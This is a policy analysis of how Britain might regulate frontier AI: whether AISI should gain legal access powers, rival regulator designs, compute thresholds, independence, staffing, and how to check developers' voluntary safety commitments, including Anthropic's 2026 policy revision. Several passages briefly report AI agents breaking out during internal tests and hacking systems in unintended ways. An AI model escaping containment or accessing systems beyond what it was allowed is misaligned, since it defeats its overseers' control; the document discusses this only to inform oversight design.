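The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and state institutes that represents China at international meetings, while the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, holds the legal power. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register before launching a public generative AI service that could influence opinion, and hundreds of services have done so. No Western country has compulsory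 checks of this kind before release. But the assessments have focused largely on content, especially whether a model will produce politically forbidden answers, and they provide little evidence about whether it could help build a weapon or escape from a test environment.

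## Choosing the legal form and powers of a British body

Parliament could leave AISI as an adviser, give it a legal right to examine models, set up a regulator beside it, or share the work among existing regulators. The MPs on the business committee want a separate regulator, and they have a fairly good case for keeping enforcement away from AISI. But that case is not a reason to keep AISI's access to models voluntary, because Parliament could give it a legal right to examine them without the power to punish the companies that built them.

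### Four possible forms

Keeping AISI as an adviser needs no Act and risks nothing that it has now. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released models, Westminster Brief reported. But the arrangement has looked unreliable before. In 2024 the Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had not been able to test unreleased models, although the companies had agreed to this at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. An Act that only recognised AISI in law would not solve this problem. In January 2025 ministers still planned such a change, to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

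Parliament could go further and require developers to give AISI their models and test results early enough for it to check them before release. This would keep the country's testers in one place and end their dependence on developers' goodwill. A developer that refused would have to face some penalty, but a court could impose it on AISI's application, much as courts already enforce other bodies' demands for documents. The weakness is that AISI would still only advise, so a company could release a model even after AISI found a dangerous capability in it.

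A separate regulator would solve that problem. AISI's scientists could keep to scientific work, and someone outside AISI would have to read their evidence critically before acting on it. But the two bodies would compete for the same few experts, decisions that had to pass through both would take longer, and each could blame the other after an accident.

The remaining choice is to rely on existing regulators: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; Ofcom, which covers communications and online safety; and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). They already have lawyers, investigators and legal powers. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, said he wanted existing regulators to apply common principles. He opposed a single AI regulator and praised AISI.

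At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). In February 2026, Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) that they needed more money and closer cooperation. The larger problem, which money would not fix, is that these bodies mostly regulate what people do with AI. A model that could help someone make a pathogen probably breaks no rule on privacy, broadcasting or competition while it sits unreleased on a developer's servers. Existing regulators are the right bodies to deal with a biased recruitment tool or an abusive chatbot, but a different body has to examine frontier models.

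### What the MPs recommended

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No law gives public bodies access to models.
3. Developers' safety claims do not need independent verification.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment during tests, and on the use of models inside a company before release.
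5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before releasing a high-risk system.
6. Developers have no duty to report incidents and near misses.
7. No authority can restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. The rules on liability and compensation are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

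A regulator would not close all of these gaps. The courts decide liability, and whistleblowing falls largely under employment law, so Parliament could act on both before any new body opened. The committee thought no single approach would be enough. It also proposed a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention.

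According to the Society for Computers and Law, the proposed regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. This matters because developers keep altering models after release, and a certificate issued for the March version is weak evidence that the version customers use in June is safe.

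The committee would sensibly have ministers set the acceptable level of risk, AISI advise and the regulator enforce, but the ministers' task is harder than it sounds. Britain's one well-known attempt to set such a level was for nuclear power. In 1988 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, suggested that a large industrial plant should expose no member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets that limit because they have failure rates for pumps and valves. No such rates exist for a model that might help a terrorist or escape its operators. Ministers would more likely have to set limits on capabilities, such as forbidding the release of a model that gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon unless its safeguards have withstood a determined attack. Developers' safety frameworks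 already contain roughly similar thresholds, but each company chooses its own.

The regulator should be separate from AISI. The committee attributes AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and says that both need protection. Giving AISI the power to halt a training run could endanger both. Developers might become guarded, and researchers who joined to study models might not want to spend their time preparing legal cases.

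Another good reason for separation is that AISI could otherwise have to judge its own work. The Prime Minister's Office says Burnham has offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation, so AISI might help a developer design a test and later have to rule on whether that test was good enough.

The committee's division leaves the bill's drafters to decide whether AISI can demand a model itself. If only the regulator can, AISI will have to ask the regulator to do so each time. It would be simpler to give AISI the right.

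### Rival designs

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, reported on 14 September 2026, two months before the business committee. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes its main proposal, a single independent statutory oversight body. The body would write codes of practice, set transparency requirements, impose sanctions and receive people's concerns about AI. Mondaq adds that it would investigate companies and keep a public record of incidents. The committee also wants prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on some uses, such as subliminal techniques.

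These members were concerned with much more than frontier models. They had heard that people often do not know when AI has been used in a decision about them, and that the Equality Act may not apply to the company that built the system. So their body would oversee the whole supply chain, from the developer to the council or bank that uses the product. That is a very large job, given that Ofcom alone employs well over a thousand people. A body that covered AI across the economy could easily spend most of its time on complaints about automated decisions and leave frontier models to a small unit.

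The human rights committee proposed a way to keep the law up to date that would also suit a narrower regulator. The Act would state principles, for example that a developer must identify serious risks and reduce them before release, and the regulator would put the detail in codes that it could revise without going back to Parliament. A principles-based regulator for frontier developers alone would be flexible and fairly small. But a company may not know whether it has complied until the regulator tells it, and the regulator's officials would have a lot of discretion.

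The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier safety, but leaves the timing open. It notes that standards and the science of AI risk are still immature, and that people disagree about whether to create the regulator soon or leave it to a later bill. If it is left, ministers might hold interim powers. The paper firmly advises the government to give a clear timeline for any later bill. Waiting would avoid writing poor test methods into law. But interim powers would have ministers making decisions about particular companies, and temporary arrangements in Whitehall can last a long time. The government has already missed its own timetable once, since it never published the consultation on binding rules that it had promised in January 2025.

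ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the most extreme risks, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) gives AISI's existing technical expertise as the main reason. A new regulator might need two or three years to recruit even much less capable staff. ControlAI has also drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit AI far more capable than people and create powers to monitor work towards it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill with the same aim in the Commons.

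The companies that host AISI's staff would probably not welcome them if AISI had to enforce a ban on what those companies are trying to build. ControlAI would presumably reply that a worthwhile ban cannot depend on the companies' goodwill.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, wants a watchdog that answers to Parliament and is independent of government and industry. According to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026), the watchdog could block deployments and require audits, including of public-sector AI.

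| Proposal | Who would enforce | What it would cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | New regulator, with AISI as technical adviser | Designated high-risk systems, from training onwards | Two bodies need the same experts |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | One new oversight body | AI across the economy | Frontier work may get lost in a huge remit |
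| Tony Blair Institute | Left open: perhaps a new regulator, now or later, with interim powers for ministers | Frontier AI | A regulator left to a later bill may never come |
| ControlAI | AISI | The most powerful AI | Testers may lose developers' trust |
| Open Rights Group | New watchdog accountable to Parliament | AI in business and the public sector | Needs expertise in very different fields |

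### Would enforcement cost AISI its access?

The usual argument against giving AISI powers is that developers would show it less. A company that invites a tester in may mention a worrying result that the tester would not have known to ask about. If the tester can stop the release, the company's lawyers will want to approve whatever staff tell the tester.

HSE, the successor to the factory inspectorate that Narayan praised in his October speech, shows that enforcement does not always destroy cooperation. Its inspectors can enter a workplace uninvited, order an employer to fix a fault, and stop dangerous work immediately. HSE also prosecutes employers. It writes the guidance that employers follow, answers their questions, and runs a laboratory in Buxton that tests equipment and investigates the causes of explosions. It has done all this since the 1970s, and employers still use its advice.

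Careful drafting can help inspectors get candid answers. An HSE inspector can require a person to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against that person. HSE's charges have caused more trouble. In 2012 it began to charge employers for an inspector's time whenever the inspector found a serious enough breach, and a government-commissioned review in 2014 heard that this had damaged HSE's reputation for impartiality. Employers who think an inspector needs the income will be careful about what they show the inspector.

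The comparison with HSE is limited because most frontier developers are in California and could withhold a model from Britain, whereas a factory in Leeds cannot choose a friendlier inspectorate abroad. HSE also inspects machines it has understood for decades. To test a new model properly, AISI may need a version with the safeguards switched off and an engineer who will explain why it behaves oddly. Legal powers can be used to make a company hand over the model, but it is hard to compel an engineer to be helpful.

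Aviation instead separates investigation from enforcement. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand wreckage, records and interviews, but it cannot punish an airline. It makes recommendations, and a separate regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, decides what airlines must do. Airlines and manufacturers cooperate closely with the investigators even though the investigators can compel them to provide evidence, which suggests that companies fear punishment more than they resent compulsion. Under this model, AISI could compel companies to give it access, and the new regulator could impose sanctions.

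A developer might still withhold information from AISI, knowing that anything it said could reach the regulator. Aviation law deals with this problem by restricting the use of some evidence, such as witness statements and cockpit recordings. A British AI Act could likewise protect informal conversations with AISI, but it would make little sense to protect a finding that a model is dangerous, since the regulator would exist to act on such findings. Developers are therefore likely to be somewhat less candid under any system that can stop a release.

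The loss needs weighing against how reliable voluntary access is. AISI's early access to American models came under threat in 2026 even though it has no enforcement powers. Every company answered the first questions from the AI Office in Brussels, but answering questions is a much smaller concession than handing over an unreleased model. The evidence gives some support for not letting AISI impose sanctions, but very little for denying it a legal right of access.

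### The case for waiting, and what the industry wants

The government prefers to choose its regulatory tools as problems arise. Narayan told Reuters in August that ministers cared about safety outcomes rather than any one regulatory mechanism, and would consider binding rules if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK. In February he had told Parliament's human rights committee that Britain would benefit from AI only if people trusted and adopted it, according to the committee transcript.

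There is a reasonable case for having waited to legislate. A law drafted in 2024 would probably have concentrated on tests before public release, but the AI agents that caused alarm in 2026 broke out during internal tests. Ministers also doubt how much a British law could achieve alone. In September peers asked for an emergency power to shut down an AI system, and the government replied that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026).

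That reply has some force against a shutdown power but much less against a right of access, which would be useful even if it only let ministers learn of a danger a month earlier. Waiting is also risky, because the sign for ministers to act on AI may be a serious accident. Lord Holmes, a Conservative who opened the June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, doubted that "wait and see" was the best approach to any issue. Breese reported in October that the government was also struggling to agree on which risks any rules should address.

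Ministers also worry about the effect on growth. The business committee thinks safeguards would help, especially by making small firms more confident about adopting AI. Either could be right, but there is little evidence specific to a frontier regulator. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* cited YouGov polling from 2025 in which nearly four in five people wanted a UK AI regulator and about three-quarters wanted statutory powers for AISI. Many people evidently supported both, so the polling doesn't settle which form the body should take.

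The largest developers have become less hostile to regulation. According to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules that concentrate on the biggest companies, require independent assessments and set conditions under which development should slow or stop. TechRadar points out that OpenAI has an interest in such rules, because a rich company can afford expensive tests and a smaller rival may not be able to. The objection is fair, but it is mostly about which companies the rules should cover. Rules that apply only to a handful of companies spending billions will not burden start-ups.

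Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out principles for legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides the testing, auditing and independent evaluators already mentioned, they include risk assessments and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that he said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. So at least one developer thinks its business can bear a short pause. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, and neither company has promised to accept a British regulator's order to stop.

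### Which developers to cover

A bill must define who has to comply before anyone can test a model under it. Drafters can choose from several measures, each of which covers a different set of companies.

The commonest is training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. For the usual type of language model, a rough formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) in use at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion such parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵, while California's law starts at 10²⁶, so this model would meet the European test and just miss the Californian one.

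A limit based on training compute is useful mainly because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins and tell the regulator in good time. But compute is a crude measure of danger, because a small model can learn a great deal from a larger model's answers, and better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. A fixed limit also catches more companies every year as chips improve.

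Capability is closer to what people are worried about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Sobel's bill takes a similar approach and would define superintelligence by its outcomes, as a system capable of causing serious damage to the UK's security, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. This definition would be difficult to apply because an official would have to show that a system could do serious damage before gaining the powers needed to find out. A strong hacking model might also already qualify, although nobody would call it superintelligent.

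Combining a compute limit with test results would probably work best. Any developer above the limit would have to register and give AISI access, and heavier duties would depend on the test results. Ministers could update the limit by secondary legislation. The business committee's phrase, "designated high-risk systems", allows this approach. It would also let ministers name systems individually, which is quick but would invite lobbying over each one.

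The duties should apply to the developer as well as to the product sold in Britain. Otherwise the law would not cover training and internal use, where the committee wants safeguards to start. But enforcement would be uneven, because a British court can easily reach Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, while a developer with only a sales office here has much less to lose. Parliament might therefore regulate the company that has invested most in the country more strictly than any other.

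### Independence from ministers

The reorganisation of July 2026 moved AI policy closer to the prime minister. Ball (2026) noted in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that this signalled a high priority for AI, although some observers worried about how it would work in practice. Being close to the prime minister is useful for a tester. When AISI's directors were alarmed in November, they could write to him, and he read their conclusion to MPs the next day. But it is dangerous for a regulator, because the prime minister's office also wants investment from the companies being regulated.

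The government's financial interests in AI are growing. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government's Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies, is to receive another £60 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new state laboratory for biological threats up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are separate from AISI, but a minister deciding whether to delay one of those companies' models would know that the company was also helping to supply a national laboratory.

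Ministers could set the AI regulator's aims without deciding individual cases, as they do in monetary policy, where the chancellor publicly sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides the interest rate. An AI Act could require ministers to publish the risk limits and put them before Parliament, but leave decisions about each company to the regulator. To overrule the regulator, ministers would have to do so in writing and publish their reasons. Fixed terms for the regulator's head and a right for companies to appeal to a tribunal would protect its decisions from pressure by both ministers and companies.

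### Money, pay and conflicts of interest

AISI's budget of about £66 million a year and its 100 or more technical staff give an idea of how much testing is possible. If half of those specialists test models for 220 days a year each, AISI has 11,000 working days for testing. If the law covers ten developers and each releases four important models a year, AISI can spend 275 working days on each model, or five people for eleven weeks. That is enough for serious work if the companies hand over the models early. With 30 developers, the figure falls to about 92 days, so a wide scope would quickly turn testing into a formality. These numbers are illustrative, and much of AISI's effort goes into research.

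The Treasury has announced an additional £120 million for AISI but has not said how many years it covers. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year and raise the budget by about 60 per cent. But money for computers is easier to use than money for staff, because few people can test a frontier model well and the developers want to hire them too.

This is why a separate regulator should not build a second laboratory. Enforcement staff would be fairly cheap. A hundred lawyers, investigators and inspectors at £120,000 each, including overheads, would cost £12 million a year, less than a fifth of AISI's budget. The regulator would need perhaps a dozen technical staff to question AISI's findings, and could leave the testing to AISI.

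Taxpayers could pay for the regulator, or developers could through a levy, as firms already do for financial regulation. A levy is fairer, but Parliament should set it in advance by a formula. HSE's experience suggests that charging only the companies found at fault would make developers suspicious of the inspectors' motives. AISI should also avoid relying on free credits from the companies it tests. The law should entitle it to any model it needs for a test.

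A body's legal form partly determines what it can pay its staff. An Act can place a body outside the ordinary civil service and let it set its own salaries, as the Bank of England does. The body could not match the developers, whose staff often own shares worth more than their salaries, but it could narrow the gap.

Those shares also create the most obvious conflict of interest. A specialist who leaves a developer for AISI may still own part of it, and would lose money if a bad report delayed its next model. Former employees also told MPs that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, and such terms may still bind someone who has joined a regulator. At the least, staff should sell their shares in developers or stay out of any case that affects those shares, and should not assess a former employer for a year or so. The law should cancel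 any contract term that stops them from telling the regulator what they know.

Moves from the regulator to AI developers are harder to control than moves the other way. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be gentle with it now. A six-month ban on taking such a job would help, but people with mortgages will not accept six months without income, so the regulator would have to pay them during the ban. At a salary of £120,000 a year, that would cost £60,000 for each person who leaves, which is affordable for a body of this size. A ban of two or three years would in theory protect the regulator's independence better, but it would probably deter many of the people the regulator most needs to hire.

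## Turning company promises into checks on the public record

A British monitor could start work before Parliament passes any Act. Developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and anyone can compare those promises with what the companies later published. This costs little and requires no permission. But most of the promises are too vague to check as written, and the companies decide how much evidence outsiders see. This monitoring is therefore much better at finding missing documents than unsafe conduct.

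### What the developers have promised

| Promise | Date | Who made it | Main content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023, with later rounds in September 2023 and July 2024 | 16 companies | Eight commitments on testing, security and openness | None; they last until regulation replaces them |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 | Publish a safety framework with thresholds, and keep to it | February 2025 for the framework |
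| Safety frameworks | From 2023, with frequent revisions | Each developer separately | Tests for stated risks, and action at stated thresholds | Set by the company |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Four layers of controls and audits | None |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Drawn up with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others | Ten general principles | None |

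President Biden's administration obtained the White House commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises what the companies promised. They said they would red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and pictures, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

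The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model the signing company had produced. The change matters to a monitor because, under the July wording, a company a year behind the leaders could have released its best model so far without the commitments applying to it.

The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the commitments.

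Britain has the best claim to follow up the Seoul commitments, because it announced them jointly with South Korea. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. The first sixteen, according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, included all seven companies that had signed at the White House in July 2023, as well as Cohere and IBM from the September round. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris, and made eight commitments:

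1. Assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and assess whether a model has crossed them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in the ability to do these things.
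6. Assign responsibility and enough resources for them inside the company.
7. Tell the public how the company is carrying out the commitments, and share more detail with trusted bodies, including its home government.
8. Explain how outsiders take part in judging the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered. None of the sixteen signatories is headquartered in Britain, since Google signed, not the London-based Google DeepMind. AISI can still ask for information as one of the "trusted actors" mentioned in the seventh commitment, but a company could share information only with the US government without breaching the wording.

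Most of the detail is in the frameworks. In March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, included documents from eleven companies, among them Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Ten of the companies were original Seoul signatories, counting xAI, which had published only a draft. The other six original signatories were already late in publishing theirs. For developers that fall under California's law or have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a framework is no longer purely voluntary.

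The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the September accord at length. The accord's four layers are a company's own controls and checks on them by an internal team, an outside assessor and a board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The four layers also don't include publishing what the auditors find, so a company could keep to the accord without outsiders being able to tell.

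The companies promised to implement controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a phrase that sounds stricter than the rest. If this is a promise about results, a single break-in like those of the summer would breach it. But because the promise is to implement controls, a company whose controls failed could still say it had kept its word. Before the next break-in, a monitor should ask the six companies which meaning they accept.

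King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, after a meeting with AI leaders in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes relations between the United States and Europe, ran the discussions in between. IT-Online (2026) reports that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The ten principles include fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, and prudence at the frontier. Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles* reports that developers must also address "potential existential risks".

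It is unclear who has promised to follow the principles. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reported that leading technology firms "agreed" them, while Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) called them guidelines "developed with" the firms. Neither article describes a signing. Until a company says in its own name that it will follow the principles, a monitor should record it as having helped to write them, and should not count attending a reception as a commitment.

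### From a promise to a test

To test a promise, a monitor has to know who must do what, by when, what triggers the duty, what evidence would show it was done, and what exceptions apply. Wang and colleagues reached a similar view after trying to score companies on the White House commitments. They recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show it was met, and that it suit the kind of company making it. They also recommend that companies report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months later.

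The second Seoul commitment, on thresholds, is a good one to practise on because it is more specific than most but still leaves a monitor much to decide.

| Question | What the Seoul text says | What the monitor has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The organisations on the list | Which company in a group answers, such as Google or Google DeepMind |
| What must they do? | Set thresholds, explain how they chose them, give examples of intolerable risk, and assess whether a model has crossed them | How to divide this into questions with a yes or no answer |
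| What triggers it? | Having a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most advanced | A dated list of the models that count |
| By when? | The framework was due by the Paris summit; the assessments have no date | A date for each assessment; "before release" would fit the first commitment |
| What evidence would show it? | It "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold | Which records are enough: the threshold, the test result, the model version and the date |
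| What exceptions apply? | A company may hold back details that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit | Who sees the withheld details instead, such as AISI |

The monitor can then put four questions to each company:

1. Did it publish its thresholds by 11 February 2025, when the Paris summit closed?
2. Does its framework explain how it chose each threshold, and describe a situation that would be intolerable?
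3. Would two competent outsiders, given the same test results, agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold?
4. Before releasing its latest frontier model, did it record a result against every threshold?

A junior official can answer the first two questions in an afternoon. Answering the third requires giving the threshold and a set of results to two people who have not discussed them, and seeing whether they agree.

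Suppose a company promises to act once a model gives "significant help" to someone making a biological weapon. Readers could disagree about whether a good summary of published papers counts, or whether the model must solve a problem that defeats amateurs. A more usable threshold might be that novices with the model pass a set planning exercise twice as often as novices with only a search engine. That threshold could still be badly chosen, but people could tell whether a model had crossed it.

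For the fourth question, the public record will often contain no evidence either way. The monitor should therefore allow four results: kept, not kept, no public evidence, and not applicable. "No public evidence" is often the accurate result, though it is uncomfortable to publish because readers want a verdict. Publishing it also gives the company something specific to answer.

A stricter question can completely change the result. METR's list shows that most of the original signatories had published some kind of framework by March 2025. A month earlier, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had announced its Seoul Commitment Tracker and reported that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed "to live up to every component" of what they promised. Both findings can be true because Meta, for example, had published a framework, but The Midas Project judged that the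 framework did not do everything the Seoul text requires. A minister could quote the METR list as good news and an opposition MP could quote the tracker as criticism, so a monitor should always publish its question next to its count.

Even a simple promise is hard to enforce if it has no date. At Bletchley, four large developers agreed to let AISI test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites. Without a date for the first test, each of the three could say it was still making arrangements.

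### A principle too general to check

The same questions have almost no clear answers for one of the Dumfries House Principles. Under this principle, as quoted in The National, developers and deployers should "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model, such as a bank with an AI assistant.

The sentence identifies who is responsible but not how they divide the responsibility or what it involves, which could be paying compensation, repairing the model, or apologising. The responsibility applies when harm is foreseeable, but a developer with a large testing team can foresee harms that a small bank cannot, and the sentence doesn't specify whose foresight counts. It gives no date and mentions no evidence. "Proportionate" allows almost any exception a company might want. The word "should" also makes the sentence advice,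 so a company that did nothing would not have broken a promise.

The principle still has some value. Judges regularly decide questions of foreseeability and shared blame, using centuries of case law and evidence from both sides. A monitor reading public documents has neither, so any mark it gave would mostly reflect its own opinions about liability.

A company could make the principle checkable. For example, it could promise that from March 2027 it will tell business customers within 72 hours of learning that its model has caused a security breach, publish the number of such notices each quarter, and delay a notice only when the police ask it to. That answers all six questions. But it would be a new promise, and only the company can make it. If the monitor wrote the promise and then marked the company down for breaking it, the company could fairly object that it had never agreed to it.

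A monitor can still write to each company that helped draft the principles, ask what it will do differently because of them, and publish the replies. At the launch, the King said he hoped people would "translate principle into practice", so companies would have little reason to see the letter as hostile. If no reply contains anything specific, the monitor should record the principle as "not checkable".

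### When a company rewrites its promise

Developers can change their voluntary promises whenever they like, and often have. Some changes to their frameworks are necessary, because a test that was hard in 2023 may be trivial now. But it is difficult to tell whether a change updates a promise or weakens it, and the best-known case has elements of both.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards could not manage the risks. In 2023 the UK government also listed being prepared to pause as good practice.

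Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published roadmaps for safety work and regular reports on risk.

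Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe. This argument has some merit. The old pledge would have heavily burdened Anthropic but not its rivals, and a company that falls far behind can no longer study the most capable models or influence how others handle them.

Critics answer that a safeguard that gives way under competition is of little use, because competition is the main reason for having one. According to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or abandoned "red lines" at which they had said they would stop. The institute, an American non-profit that rates AI companies and campaigns on the dangers of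 advanced AI, feared that this would push other companies to lower their standards too. Its reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has drawn a similar conclusion about voluntary rules. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes him as saying that when changes to individual companies' self-regulation matter so much, it is "a giant flashing sign that it should be a regulated thing". Ritchie wants the law to enforce what companies agreed at Seoul.

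The new condition is also harder for a monitor to check than the old one. An outsider had some chance of judging whether Anthropic's safeguards met its published standard. Now the outsider would have to judge whether Anthropic has a significant lead, which depends on what OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies have not yet released, and Anthropic itself doesn't fully know that.

After the revision, it is also unclear whether Anthropic is still keeping the fourth Seoul commitment. Signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, and the sentence has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. But the Seoul text lets companies' approaches to all eight commitments "evolve" if they explain the change in public, which Anthropic did. This wording gives the company a defence, though if it allows a company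 to drop the promise to stop, that promise never committed signatories to much.

Dropping a pledge is different from breaking it. To show a breach, a monitor would need evidence that Anthropic developed or released a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The public record does not establish that it did. A fair entry for February 2026 would be that the company had loosened its framework, had published its reasons, and no longer had a rule that matched the fourth Seoul commitment.

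A monitor can prepare for the next revision by keeping a dated copy of every version, because Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove old documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. The monitor should then go through each new version clause by clause and mark every change as stricter, looser or merely clearer. Companies tend to announce a revision as a whole, and a long new section on governance can distract readers from the removal of one sentence about stopping.

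An oversight body should judge a company's conduct against the version of its commitments in force at the time. If a company released a model in January and relaxed the relevant rule in February, the release still has to meet the earlier rule. The dates also show whether the company changed a threshold just as one of its models was approaching it. That timing is a good reason to ask for the test results, though it proves nothing by itself, since a company naturally thinks hardest about a threshold when it gets near one.

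The monitor could also usefully report against the old version of a policy for a year or so after a change. If the old policy would have required a pause in June and the new one did not, MPs would know what the revision had changed in practice and could ask the company about a particular model. The monitor should not call this a breach, because the company had withdrawn the rule. If every loosening were treated as a broken promise, companies would learn to avoid specific promises, and the monitor would have even fewer specific commitments to check.

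A company may pause even when it has no duty to, as Anthropic did when it announced a six-week delay in November. The monitor can record the delay as conduct and give the company credit for it. But the wording of the commitment still matters, because without a stated duty to pause, the monitor has no rule for judging whether six weeks was long enough.

### Scoring companies from public documents

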